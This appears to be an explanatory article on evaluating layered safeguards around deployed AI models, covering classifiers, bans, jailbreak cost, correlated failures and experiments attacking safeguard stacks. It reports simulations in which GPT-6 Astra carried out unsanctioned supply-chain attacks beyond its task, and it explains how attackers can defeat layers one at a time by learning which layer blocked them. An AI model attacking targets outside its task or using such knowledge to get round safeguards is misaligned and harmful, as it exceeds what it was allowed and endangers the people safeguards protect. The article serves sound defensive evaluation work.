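# Measuring the safeguards of deployed AI systems from outside

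## The layers around a deployed model and what an outsider can see

AI safeguards are the measures a company puts around an AI model to keep people from misusing it. A model that helps a security engineer find a flaw in a network can help an intruder find the same flaw, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic surround their strongest models with filters, identity checks, usage limits and account bans. Together these measures make up a safeguard stack, and each measure is a layer.

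Governments, researchers and customers have reason to ask how much protection a given stack of safeguards provides, but very few of them can look inside one. Companies also differ in how much they publish. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared what four developers wrote about their defences against biological misuse. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic had published a reasonable outline and decent evidence, Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing on the subject, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were. Most outsiders therefore have to measure safeguards by sending requests to the product and recording what comes back.

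### One request, from login to patch

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete stack of safeguards for a hypothetical developer. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published shortly before it released its model GPT-6 Astra, describes parts of a real one. Together, the two documents let a reader follow a single request most of the way through. Suppose a person with no background in computer security wants an AI assistant to help break into a company's network.

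This person needs an account, which the developer in the hypothetical stack ties to a real identity through a know-your-customer check, a term from banking. The check does little to stop a first bad request, but it makes it hard for a banned user to open another account. A rate limit caps how many requests the account can send in a given time, which matters most against programs that try thousands of variations on one question.

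The text of the request then goes to an input classifier, a separate model that labels requests as allowed or blocked. If the label is "blocked", the person gets a rejection at once, the system logs the incident, and the text never reaches the main model.

If the request passes, it reaches the main model, which developers have trained to refuse certain kinds of request. This refusal training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so removing it requires a differently trained version of the model, not just a change of settings. While the model works, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers. Activations are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes between input and output, and a classifier that reads them can in principle detect signs of abuse that the wording of the request hides. An output classifier then checks the finished answer. In Clymer and colleagues'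 design, it reads the question and answer together, which makes sense because many answers look harmless without the question.

The later layers act after the person has received an answer or been refused one. OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" among its measures, meaning that it looks for abuse after the fact, and it has widened its monitoring of high-risk users to include more context. In the hypothetical stack, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. If the logged incidents are serious enough, a human reviews them and reports the user to the authorities.

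The last layer is patching against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a system to give help its safeguards should have blocked. The hypothetical developer collects jailbreaks from its own logs, the internet and people it pays to report them, adds them to the training data for the model and the classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours.

A real stack may lack some of these parts or have them in a different order, and one model can have several stacks. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers, and recommends that companies report on each major configuration separately. A measurement made in a chat app may therefore not hold for the same model accessed through an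 API.

### System, access and maintenance safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before and after release, divides these layers into three groups in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards, which include refusal training and all the classifiers, keep people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep people who would seek that behaviour from using the system at all. Maintenance safeguards, such as patching and bounties, keep the others effective over time. Rate limits fit awkwardly because they slow users down without shutting them out. The scheme doesn't cover protection against model theft.

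The grouping is useful to a tester mainly because it shows what a quick test leaves out. Someone who spends an afternoon typing harmful requests into a chatbot learns something about the system safeguards, but little about how hard it is to come back after a ban and nothing about whether a successful jailbreak will still work next week. The GovAI report finds this gap across the field, where current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and leave parts of the stack, including access controls and monitoring after release, largely unexamined.

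The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts safeguards by function in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). One category, "capability limitation", is easy for a tester to overlook. Developers change the training process, for instance by filtering the training data, so that the model never acquires certain dangerous knowledge. Nobody can switch this off for a test, and if it works, the model looks less able.

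### What the customer sees

A customer gets an answer, a refusal, an error, a delay or a suspension. Each has several possible causes, and the product rarely shows which one was responsible.

| What the customer sees | What may have caused it |
|---|---|
| A refusal in words | Refusal training; a stricter policy for this particular account; a classifier that put a stock message in place of the answer |
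| An error, or a task that stops | An input or output classifier; the rate limit; an ordinary technical fault |
| A delay or pause | An extra safety check; a monitor that waits for the user to confirm an action; busy servers |
| A vague or poor answer | The limits of the model; a partial refusal; a silent switch to a weaker model |
| A suspended account | An automatic count of flagged requests; a human reviewer; a billing or identity problem |

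The same event can look different depending on how a user reaches the model. When OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be asked to review the action, while on the API the task just stops. OpenAI also warns that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no visible connection to cybersecurity. When safeguards prevent a harmless request from being answered, that is a false refusal, and a tester who counts every block as a success will give a very good score to a crude filter that blocks too much.

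A classifier typically produces a score, and the company sets the threshold at which it blocks content. Outsiders also can't see this threshold, and the company can change it or retrain the classifier without an announcement. A test result may therefore be out of date within days.

Testing can also change the safeguards being measured. OpenAI applies a more conservative refusal policy to accounts it assesses as higher risk. A researcher who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one account may well trigger that policy, and so measure stricter safeguards than a new customer would meet. The results would then overstate the protection against someone who makes a single, careful request from an account with no history of harmful requests.

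A tester with black-box access sees only what a customer sees. Grey-box access adds some information or permission that customers lack, such as each classifier's verdict or a promise not to ban the account. Clymer and colleagues use grey-box access in their main evaluation. Their red team, the people a developer employs to test the system by attacking it, keep their accounts throughout. When the developer would have banned them, it tells them and adds a time penalty to their score.

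The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box don't have settled meanings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) bases them on how much of the model's internals a tester can see. A grey-box tester sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and a white-box tester sees all of them and can retrain the model. On this scale, someone who queries a model with its classifiers disabled can still count as black-box. For safeguards, it seems better to separate black-box from grey-box testing by whether the tester sees more than a customer does, because a tester who knows which classifier blocked a request can concentrate on that classifier, while an ordinary attacker has to guess.

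### Why a test of the bare model answers another question

Some of the most widely reported tests of AI models leave out most of the layers in a deployed system. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes a model, which is the trained neural network, from a system, which is something larger built with that model. A bare-model test switches off the measures around the model, though the model's refusal training may remain. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) draws a similar distinction for biology, where tests of a model, a configured system and a set of safeguards may support different conclusions.

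AISI ran two such tests on OpenAI's models in the autumn of 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a cyber range, a simulated company network on which models or people practise attacks, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A misconfiguration in the range makes the result a somewhat weaker measure of skill.

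These results show what the models can do, but they don't measure OpenAI's safeguards. The institute tested with the cyber safeguards disabled and warns that the results don't reflect public deployment. The range result would be 12 out of 12 whether the public stack blocks every attempt at an attack like this or none. The $168 covers only the model's work, and a customer would also have to pay for getting past the stack.

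The September test, reported in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), examined what a model will do unprompted. Researchers told the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether it would attack targets outside the task. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. The institute turned off the cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such behaviour, because it wanted to see "what the model attempts with no interventions".

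Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when the researchers spelled out that anything not listed was out of scope. The institute says the test's main limitation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation.

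OpenAI's own tests a few weeks earlier, also run without active cyber safeguards, had recorded no attempts by Astra to attack the systems around its assigned task. The two sets of scenarios differed, and a tendency that appears in one can evidently be absent from the other. Neither result shows how well the safeguards work. If the classifiers had been on, they might have stopped all of the attacks in AISI's simulations or hardly any.

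AISI uses "deliberately permissive conditions" to learn what models can do, according to its *Incident Report* on an earlier cyber evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This is harder to learn from the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues note that its guardrails can hide how capable the model is, and that rate limits may prevent a tester from collecting enough runs for a statistically meaningful result. An outsider who attacks the public product and gets nothing useful can't tell whether the safeguards held or the model never had the ability.

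An evaluator needs to test the bare model as a baseline, then test it separately with the stack switched on. Clymer and colleagues build the baseline into their scoring. They grade each answer a red team extracts on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same assistant's answer before any safeguards. Their baseline is a version of the model that developers have trained to answer every request. This is stricter than only turning off the classifiers, because it removes refusal training too.

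### Success rates and the cost of a jailbreak

The most common measure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of either harmful requests or individual attempts that produce a harmful answer. Counting by request and counting by attempt can give very different figures. If a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests ten times and every request works exactly once, the rate is 100% by request and 10% by attempt.

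If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5%, the chance is about 64% after twenty attempts and 92% after fifty. Real attempts on the same request resemble one another, so assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances. The formula also ignores bans, which can cut off an attacker after failed attempts. Still, a 5% success rate per attempt is much weaker protection than it sounds if the attacker can keep trying.

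The meaning of a result also depends on how much of the stack the test covers. A component test examines one layer alone, while an end-to-end test attacks the whole stack as users meet it. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, the refusal layer refused 91.5% of requests in Astra and 59% in GPT-5.6 Sol. Read as attack success rates, these figures are 8.5% and 41%, a large improvement in that layer. They don't measure what share of the remaining 8.5% the classifiers would catch, which depends on whether the layers tend to miss the same requests.

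Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes benefits of testing controls both individually and in combination. Testing them individually locates weaknesses earlier and more precisely. Combined tests better reflect realistic conditions and can expose problems that arise between parts that each work properly alone. Outsiders with black-box access can usually test only the combination, since they can't isolate a layer they can't see.

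A success rate also leaves out attack cost, which is the money, time or accounts an attacker needs to reach a stated goal. Attack cost depends heavily on whether a jailbreak works once or many times. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies differ in how strictly they define it. Clymer and colleagues use a very strict definition, which requires a procedure that is automatic, or trivial for a human to carry out, and that turns any question into an input whose answer matches what unrestricted access would give.

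Testers care so much about universal jailbreaks because they can save an attacker a lot of time. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 harmful questions. If a fresh jailbreak for each takes two hours, the list takes 200 hours. A universal jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find and one minute to apply gets through the same list in under 42 hours, and is faster overall after about twenty questions. Every further question takes a minute, until the company notices and patches the hole. Anyone who copies the method skips the 40 hours.

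## How much protection several layers should give

A harmful request that gets past a model's refusal training still has to get past the classifiers. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains it as having several protections, so that a system can stay safe even if some fail. Nuclear power stations rely on it, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles.

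Finding out how much safety each extra layer adds is much harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual estimate multiplies the layers' miss rates. If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, two layers should miss 1%, three 0.1%, and six one in a million. But this is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

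### Two layers and one correlation

Let *p*₁ be the share of harmful requests that pass the first layer, *p*₂ the share that pass the second, and *ρ* the correlation between the two layers' misses. The correlation is 0 if the layers fail independently. For two layers with equal miss rates, it is 1 if they miss exactly the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of requests that pass both layers as:

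*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the simple multiplication, and the second corrects it for correlation. If both layers miss 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, which gives these results:

| Correlation | Harmful requests that pass both layers | Second layer's miss rate on requests the first layer missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
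| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the stack lets through more than five times as many harmful requests as multiplying the layers' miss rates would predict. This is because the second layer adds protection only against requests that the first layer misses, and it catches just 45% of those (last column), compared with 90% of harmful requests overall.

A second layer can still help when its misses are correlated with the first layer's. Here it cuts the pass rate from 10% to 5.5%, and Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer provides some gain whenever it blocks anything the first one admits. But testing each layer separately doesn't show how large the gain is. Two layers that each miss 10% could together miss anything from 0%, if each catches everything the other misses, to 10%, if one adds nothing.

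A low correlation between two layers' misses is easy to misread when one layer is much better than the other. Suppose one layer misses 2% of requests and the other misses 20%. The highest correlation they can have is about 0.29. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so the two together still miss 2% of requests, the same as the stronger layer alone.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured correlations between gates that check an AI agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. Two of the gates were language models, and each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions it should have blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. They did so 5.2% of the time, a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing language models from different companies brought no clear advantage. But when Yang paired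 one of the language models with a set of fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% alone, both missed only 1.3%, very close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The actions came from fixed collections that nobody was adapting to get past the gates, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic but can't predict how the gates would do against an attacker.

Yang also found that improving one layer doesn't always improve the whole stack. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth when that layer was tested alone, but it didn't reduce the number of actions that got past the rules and three language models combined. The original rules had caught some actions that all three models missed, but the extra rules newly blocked only actions that at least one of the models already blocked.

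### Why layers miss the same requests

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. For some safety-critical systems, they had separate teams write the same program and ran the versions side by side, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Of these, 23 got more than 99.9% of a million test cases right. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. For instance, more than one student made the mistake of forgetting one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

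Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical model in 1985 that explains how programs written by separate teams can fail together. Its main idea, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) describe it in *Modelling software design diversity*, is that some inputs are harder than others. Even if the teams never communicate, their programs will tend to fail together on the hard inputs.

The same thing can happen to safeguards. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to spot and 10% are hard. Each of two filters misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, or 10% overall, and their errors are independent within each group. Together they miss 0.25% of the easy requests and about 30% of the hard ones, or 3.25% of the total. Across all requests, the filters' errors have a correlation of 0.25, entirely because some requests are harder to spot than others. Multiplying the overall miss rates underestimates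 how many requests get through, by a factor that grows with each added filter. Five such filters would let through about 0.5% of harmful requests, while multiplication predicts 0.001%.

Newer evidence suggests that AI models share blind spots much as student programmers do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs. This matters for safeguards because many layers are language models.

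Backups still help. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs from the 1986 experiment, voting by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. They also describe a later model by Littlewood and Miller, in which project managers force the teams to use different methods. A problem that is hard for one method may then be easy for another, so the correlation can fall, in principle below zero. Yang's pairing of fixed rules with a language model is a modern example of using different methods, and the correlation there was close to zero.

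### What an attacker does with a shared weakness

The calculations so far take the mix of easy and hard requests as given, but an attacker can choose it. In the two-filter example, an attacker who identifies the hard requests and sends only those will get about 30% of them past both filters, even though the measured pass rate was 3.25%. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the comparison with unreliable software fails here. The inputs to software don't change to exploit its faults, but people attacking a safeguard stack look for what its layers have in common. A correlation measured against a weak attacker may therefore make the layers look more different than they are.

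*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) uses the internet's thirteen root name servers as an example. The design lets any one of them keep the service going, but how much protection the others add depends on the type of attack. Physically attacking all thirteen takes close to thirteen times the effort of attacking one, as does breaking in by guessing a separate password for each. But if they all run software with the same defect, someone who finds it can break into all thirteen with almost no extra work.

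For AI safeguards, a shared defect might be a topic or writing style missing from the training data of two classifiers. An attacker would then need to find only one gap to get past both, even if different teams had built the classifiers.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend what they call tailored diversity, in which each layer is especially strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others. To know whether a stack has this property, testers need a score for each type of attack, because an average hides it. Suppose two types of attack are equally common, and two layers perform like this:

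| | Layer 1 misses | Layer 2 misses | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| Type B | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Average | 21% | 17.5% | 3.5% |

Each layer has a high average miss rate, but one misses only 2% of type A attacks and the other only 5% of type B. An attack must get past both layers, so together they let through at most 2% of type A and 5% of type B, however correlated their misses are. Even an attacker who sends only type B gets at most 5% through. These limits cover only the tested types, and an attacker may come up with an untested type C.

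### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed show that attacking two layers separately and comparing which harmful goals were reachable doesn't measure whether the layers fail together in the sense the formula uses. This is because the attacker writes new prompts for each layer. They distinguish three quantities.

To measure behaviour-level co-vulnerability, the tester attacks each of the two layers separately, with prompts designed for that layer, and records which harmful goals can be achieved against both.

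For prompt-level co-failure, both layers receive the same prompt, word for word, and the tester records whether both let it through. The joint pass formula describes this quantity, not the other two.

The assembled-stack residual is what gets through when the tester attacks the whole stack as it runs. This is what a real attacker faces.

It might seem that a tester could work out one of these from the other two. Here are four invented stacks of two layers each, with results for ten harmful goals and a fixed set of 100 prompts:

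| | Goals reachable past each layer alone | Prompts that pass both layers | Goals reachable through the whole stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack 1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 10 |
| Stack 2 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
| Stack 3 | 10 of 10 | 50 of 100 | 0 of 10 |
| Stack 4 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 10 |

In Stack 1, each layer is easy to fool, but the other layer catches any wording that fools it. Stack 2 has the same results in the first two columns but gives no protection. Its 100 prompts came from attacks on single layers, and a tester who attacks both layers at once can find other wordings that fool both. So co-vulnerability and co-failure together don't determine the residual.

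In Stack 3, half of the prompts pass both layers when each layer reads the original text. But when the stack runs, the first layer rewrites the prompt before the second sees it, and the second catches the rewritten version. Stacks 1 and 3 therefore match on co-vulnerability and the residual but differ on co-failure. Stack 4, in which one layer blocks everything, matches Stack 1 on co-failure and the residual but has the opposite co-vulnerability.

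This confusion is easy to fall into. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work measured co-vulnerability but described defences that "fail on the same inputs". When they later attacked whole stacks, more attempts usually got through than the single-layer results had suggested.

Of the three, an outsider with black-box access can usually measure only the residual.

### Layers in sequence

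The joint pass formula applies to layers in parallel, where each checks the same text. A deployed stack usually runs its layers in sequence. If each layer only allows or blocks the text without changing it, running them in sequence doesn't change what gets through, because a request must still pass every layer. The order then affects only the amount of computation, and a company will normally put the checks that need the least computation first.

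The order of the layers matters when one of them changes the text that later layers check. A layer may, for example, rewrite the user's prompt or add instructions to it. The main model makes the biggest change, since it turns a request into an answer. An output classifier checks that answer, which the attacker controls only indirectly. A harmful request has to get past the input checks and also lead the model to write an answer that the output classifier will allow, which may be much harder than doing either alone.

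Layers can also interfere with each other. *The Price of Safety* (2026) reports that when four defences for an AI agent's memory were wrapped around one another, one could no longer reach the stored memories and failed on every question. The problem was noticed because the defence crashed, and it was fixed before the main tests, but the paper points out that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same components in a different order as a different system, and warn that a measurement of one order doesn't transfer to another.

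### Why it matters which layer said no

How long an attack takes to find depends partly on what the attacker learns from each failure. A combination lock with three dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 1,000 combinations. If the lock gives no sign until it opens, a thief may have to try all of them. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, with at most ten tries each, or 30 altogether. If the thief knows the owner has set every dial to the same number, ten tries are enough, however many dials the lock has.

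| Most tries needed | 3 dials | 4 dials | 6 dials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clicks | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Each dial clicks | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Same number on every dial | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Layers of safeguards are like the dials on a combination lock. If the lock gives no sign when a single dial is right, each new ten-number dial multiplies the work of guessing by ten. If each dial clicks at its correct number, an attacker can solve the dials one at a time, and a new dial adds at most ten tries. Layers that share a defect are like dials that all use the same number, so adding more of them gives no extra protection.

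Several layers can protect a system much better if it gives the same response whichever layer blocks a request. Suppose there are three independent layers, and one variation in 100 gets past any given layer. An attacker who learns only that a request failed needs about a million tries on average. An attacker who can see which layer blocked the request can work on one layer at a time, and in the best case needs about 300 tries.

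In the attacker's best case, a prompt that passes one layer keeps passing it while the attacker works on the next. But changing a prompt to pass the second layer may make it fail the first again. The more the layers interfere like this, the less the extra information helps, and real stacks probably fall between the two extremes. The weakness is still real. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence.

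Companies can make it harder for attackers to tell which layer blocked them by giving every blocked request the same vague response, but then honest users blocked by mistake won't know what to change. A grey-box red team may be able to tell which layer blocked a request when an ordinary attacker can't, which matters when interpreting its test results. All of these attempt counts assume that the attacker can keep trying, which account bans are meant to prevent.

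### False refusals add up too

A request, harmful or harmless, has to pass every layer to succeed, so each extra layer is another chance to turn away a legitimate user. If two layers wrongly block shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of harmless requests, together they block *f*₁ + *f*₂ minus the share that both would block.

Suppose each of two layers wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests. If their mistakes are independent, the stack blocks 9.75% of harmless requests. At a correlation of 0.5 it blocks about 7.4%, and if the layers block exactly the same requests it blocks only 5%. Correlation between layers therefore reduces the number of harmless requests blocked, although it also weakens the stack against attackers.

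However, two layers can be highly correlated in how they treat harmful requests and only weakly correlated in how they treat harmless ones, or the reverse. The ideal pair would miss different harmful requests and wrongly block the same harmless ones, but such a pair may not exist for a given danger.

Because most users are harmless, adding a layer can block a very large number of harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests for every 1,000 harmful ones, and its single layer misses 10% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. The service then adds a second layer with the same error rates. If the correlation between the two layers' errors is 0.5 for both harmful and harmless requests, the second layer stops 45 more harmful requests and blocks 23,750 more harmless ones, or more than 500 for each additional harmful request stopped. That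 may be acceptable if the harmful requests are about biological weapons, and far too many if they are about something minor.

A company can limit total false refusals by making each layer less strict, but this reduces protection. If it will accept 5% false refusals overall, a single layer can wrongly block 5% of harmless requests, while five independent layers can wrongly block only about 1% each. To reach 1%, the company has to raise each classifier's threshold, which makes each one miss more harmful requests.

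Layers can also cause false refusals together that none of them causes alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small open model and sent it 100 harmless requests. When they tested each safeguard separately, 60 requests went unanswered in at least one test. The total would have been 81 if the safeguards had made mistakes independently, so they often blocked the same requests. With all seven running together, 83 requests went unanswered, including 23 that had been answered in every separate test. Two of the safeguards change how the model produces its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither had caused alone.

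## Experiments on stacks that researchers can take apart

Researchers who build their own stack around a model with published weights can switch off one layer and leave the others running, which a customer can't do with a commercial product. They can attack each layer alone, attack the whole stack, and check whether the results for the layers predicted the result for the stack.

The most detailed experiment of this kind seems to be one in which seven safeguards together left 83 of 100 harmless requests unanswered. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) published the first version in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, and Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the work with stricter controls. Their findings differ on whether testing the safeguards individually makes a stack look too strong or too weak.

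### Seven safeguards around a small model

In the later version, Alotaibi and Ahmed put the seven layers around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak refusal training. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, which refuses much more readily. They took 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench, a public set of test requests, along with 100 harmless requests written to match. For each harmful goal and each layer, an automated attack searched for a prompt that would get past the layer and achieve the goal. They ran everything three times with different random seeds, so each success rate is based on 300 attempts.

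They used two attacks that find prompts by different methods. The long search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per goal, and the short search tried 24. These are the results for Vicuna with one layer switched on at a time:

| Layer | What it does | Long search succeeds | Short search succeeds | Harmless requests unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
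| Token check | Blocks text with unusual surface statistics | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads activations near the start of the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Safety prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Majority vote | Answers several altered copies of the request and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
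| Guard model | A separate language model that classifies requests and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the long search. The majority vote helped a little, and the other five layers had no detectable effect in the experiment. Two of those five did slightly worse than no layer at all, but that doesn't mean they helped the attacker, because the searches against defended models continued from prompts that already worked on the bare model and so had more time.

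A weaker test would have made some of these layers look very effective. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain wording but none of the prompts that the long search produced. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from a standard precomputed attack but none from the long search.

The short search changes the ranking. It had a thirtieth of the long search's budget and did worse against every layer except the guard model, where its success rate was six times as high. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard is still useful, since 81% of the short search's attempts fail against it. However, 78% fail even when there is no safeguard. The extra search time against defended models may partly explain why the difference is so small, but on these figures the guard gave very little protection against the short search. The safety prompt, which had no effect on the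 long search, cut the short search's success rate from 22% to 7%.

A tester who used only the long search would have kept the guard model and dropped the safety prompt, while one who used only the short search might have done the opposite. A stack with both would have one strong layer against each attack, which is the tailored diversity that Littlewood and Strigini recommend, although the safety prompt causes many false refusals. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) reports a similar result for detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Which detector was best depended on the test conditions.

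A language model graded the answers behind all these success rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed had it judge each answer five times and took the majority verdict. One of the two researchers also labelled 618 answers by hand, most of them chosen because the grader had trouble with them, and judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Using the human labels raised each layer's success rate by at most six percentage points. That is far too little to explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but it could easily change the order of the weaker layers.

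### The stack against the prediction from its parts

To predict how the whole stack would perform, Alotaibi and Ahmed counted the goals that the long search had achieved against every layer when each was tested alone. This is more careful than multiplying the search's success rates against the layers, because it accounts for some goals being easy whichever layer is in place. Multiplying the six success rates, leaving out the guard model, gives about 14%, which is far too low, partly because each rate already includes attempts that fail against the bare model.

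They then attacked the assembled stacks directly:

| Stack around Vicuna | Predicted from component tests | Best single layer | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and token check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Early and middle probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle probe and safety prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
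| Token check and majority vote | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The top row is a weak test of prediction because the guard model stops so much that any method would predict a number near zero. In the other five rows, the attacker did better than the component tests predicted in all three runs. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone, so adding the second layer would have increased computing time and false refusals with no measurable gain in protection.

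Six layers together scored 57%, compared with 65% for the best single layer (lower is better). But the component tests had implied 47%, so the combination achieved less than half of the expected improvement.

Llama-2 with no added layers let through only 15% of attempts. Six layers together let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%, and the best single layer let through 5.3%. With the guard model added, the attack failed all 300 times, which Alotaibi and Ahmed rightly report as no success within their search budget.

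Component tests also underestimated false refusals, predicting 60 unanswered requests where the whole stack left 83. The stack answered only two of another 400 harmless requests, which came from a benchmark designed to detect excessive refusal. The guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and left 26% of the matched harmless requests unanswered. Adding six more layers reduced the share of attacks let through to about 2% but raised the share of harmless requests left unanswered to 83%, too high for a commercial product.

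### Why the earlier version found the opposite

In the first version of the experiment, component tests predicted that six layers without the guard model would let through 19% of attacks. When Jabbar and the other researchers attacked those six layers together, their search found no prompt that all six would accept. They concluded that the prediction had been too pessimistic.

The filters' thresholds and the search both changed between the first and second versions, so it is hard to say which change reversed the result. The token check looked much stronger in the first version because the researchers set its threshold using the same harmless requests they later tested it on. When they set the threshold using other text, the check's miss rate rose from 35% to 64%.

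Alotaibi and Ahmed now describe a prediction from component tests as "a best case". If the zero in the first version was genuine, that description is too strong, because the stack did better than predicted. But the zero may reflect a weak search rather than a strong stack. In another pipeline that researchers built in the open, ordinary attacks succeeded 0% of the time, while an attack designed for the pipeline succeeded 71% of the time.

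### Two attacks on no defence at all

If an attacker achieves mostly the same goals against two filters tested separately, that alone doesn't show that the filters share a blind spot or that one of them should be removed. Alotaibi and Ahmed demonstrated this with a control. They ran the long search against the bare model three times, changing only the random seed, and found that the goals achieved in each run had an average correlation of 0.62 with no filter in place.

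The repeat runs correlate because some goals are easier to achieve than others, and the search tends to succeed on the easy ones each time. A shared blind spot can't explain the correlation, because those runs had no safeguards. Among the 15 pairs of layers that didn't include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the repeat-run average, while the three repeat-run estimates differed by up to 0.094. None of these pairs failed together detectably more often than two runs of the attack with no safeguards.

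The layers still don't fail independently, so multiplying their miss rates gives the wrong miss rate for the whole stack. But the control rules out attributing the overlap to a particular pair of layers. If a designer saw a correlation of 0.60 between two filters and replaced one, the new pair might well have the same correlation.

Differences in how hard the goals are explain 71% of the correlation on Vicuna by one method of calculation and 83% by another. On Llama-2, the first method gives only 34%. The control became unreliable there because the attack rarely succeeded, and the three repeat-run correlations were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had stopped after two runs, they would have had only the 0.50, found no pair above it, and reported a clear confirmation that the third run did not support.

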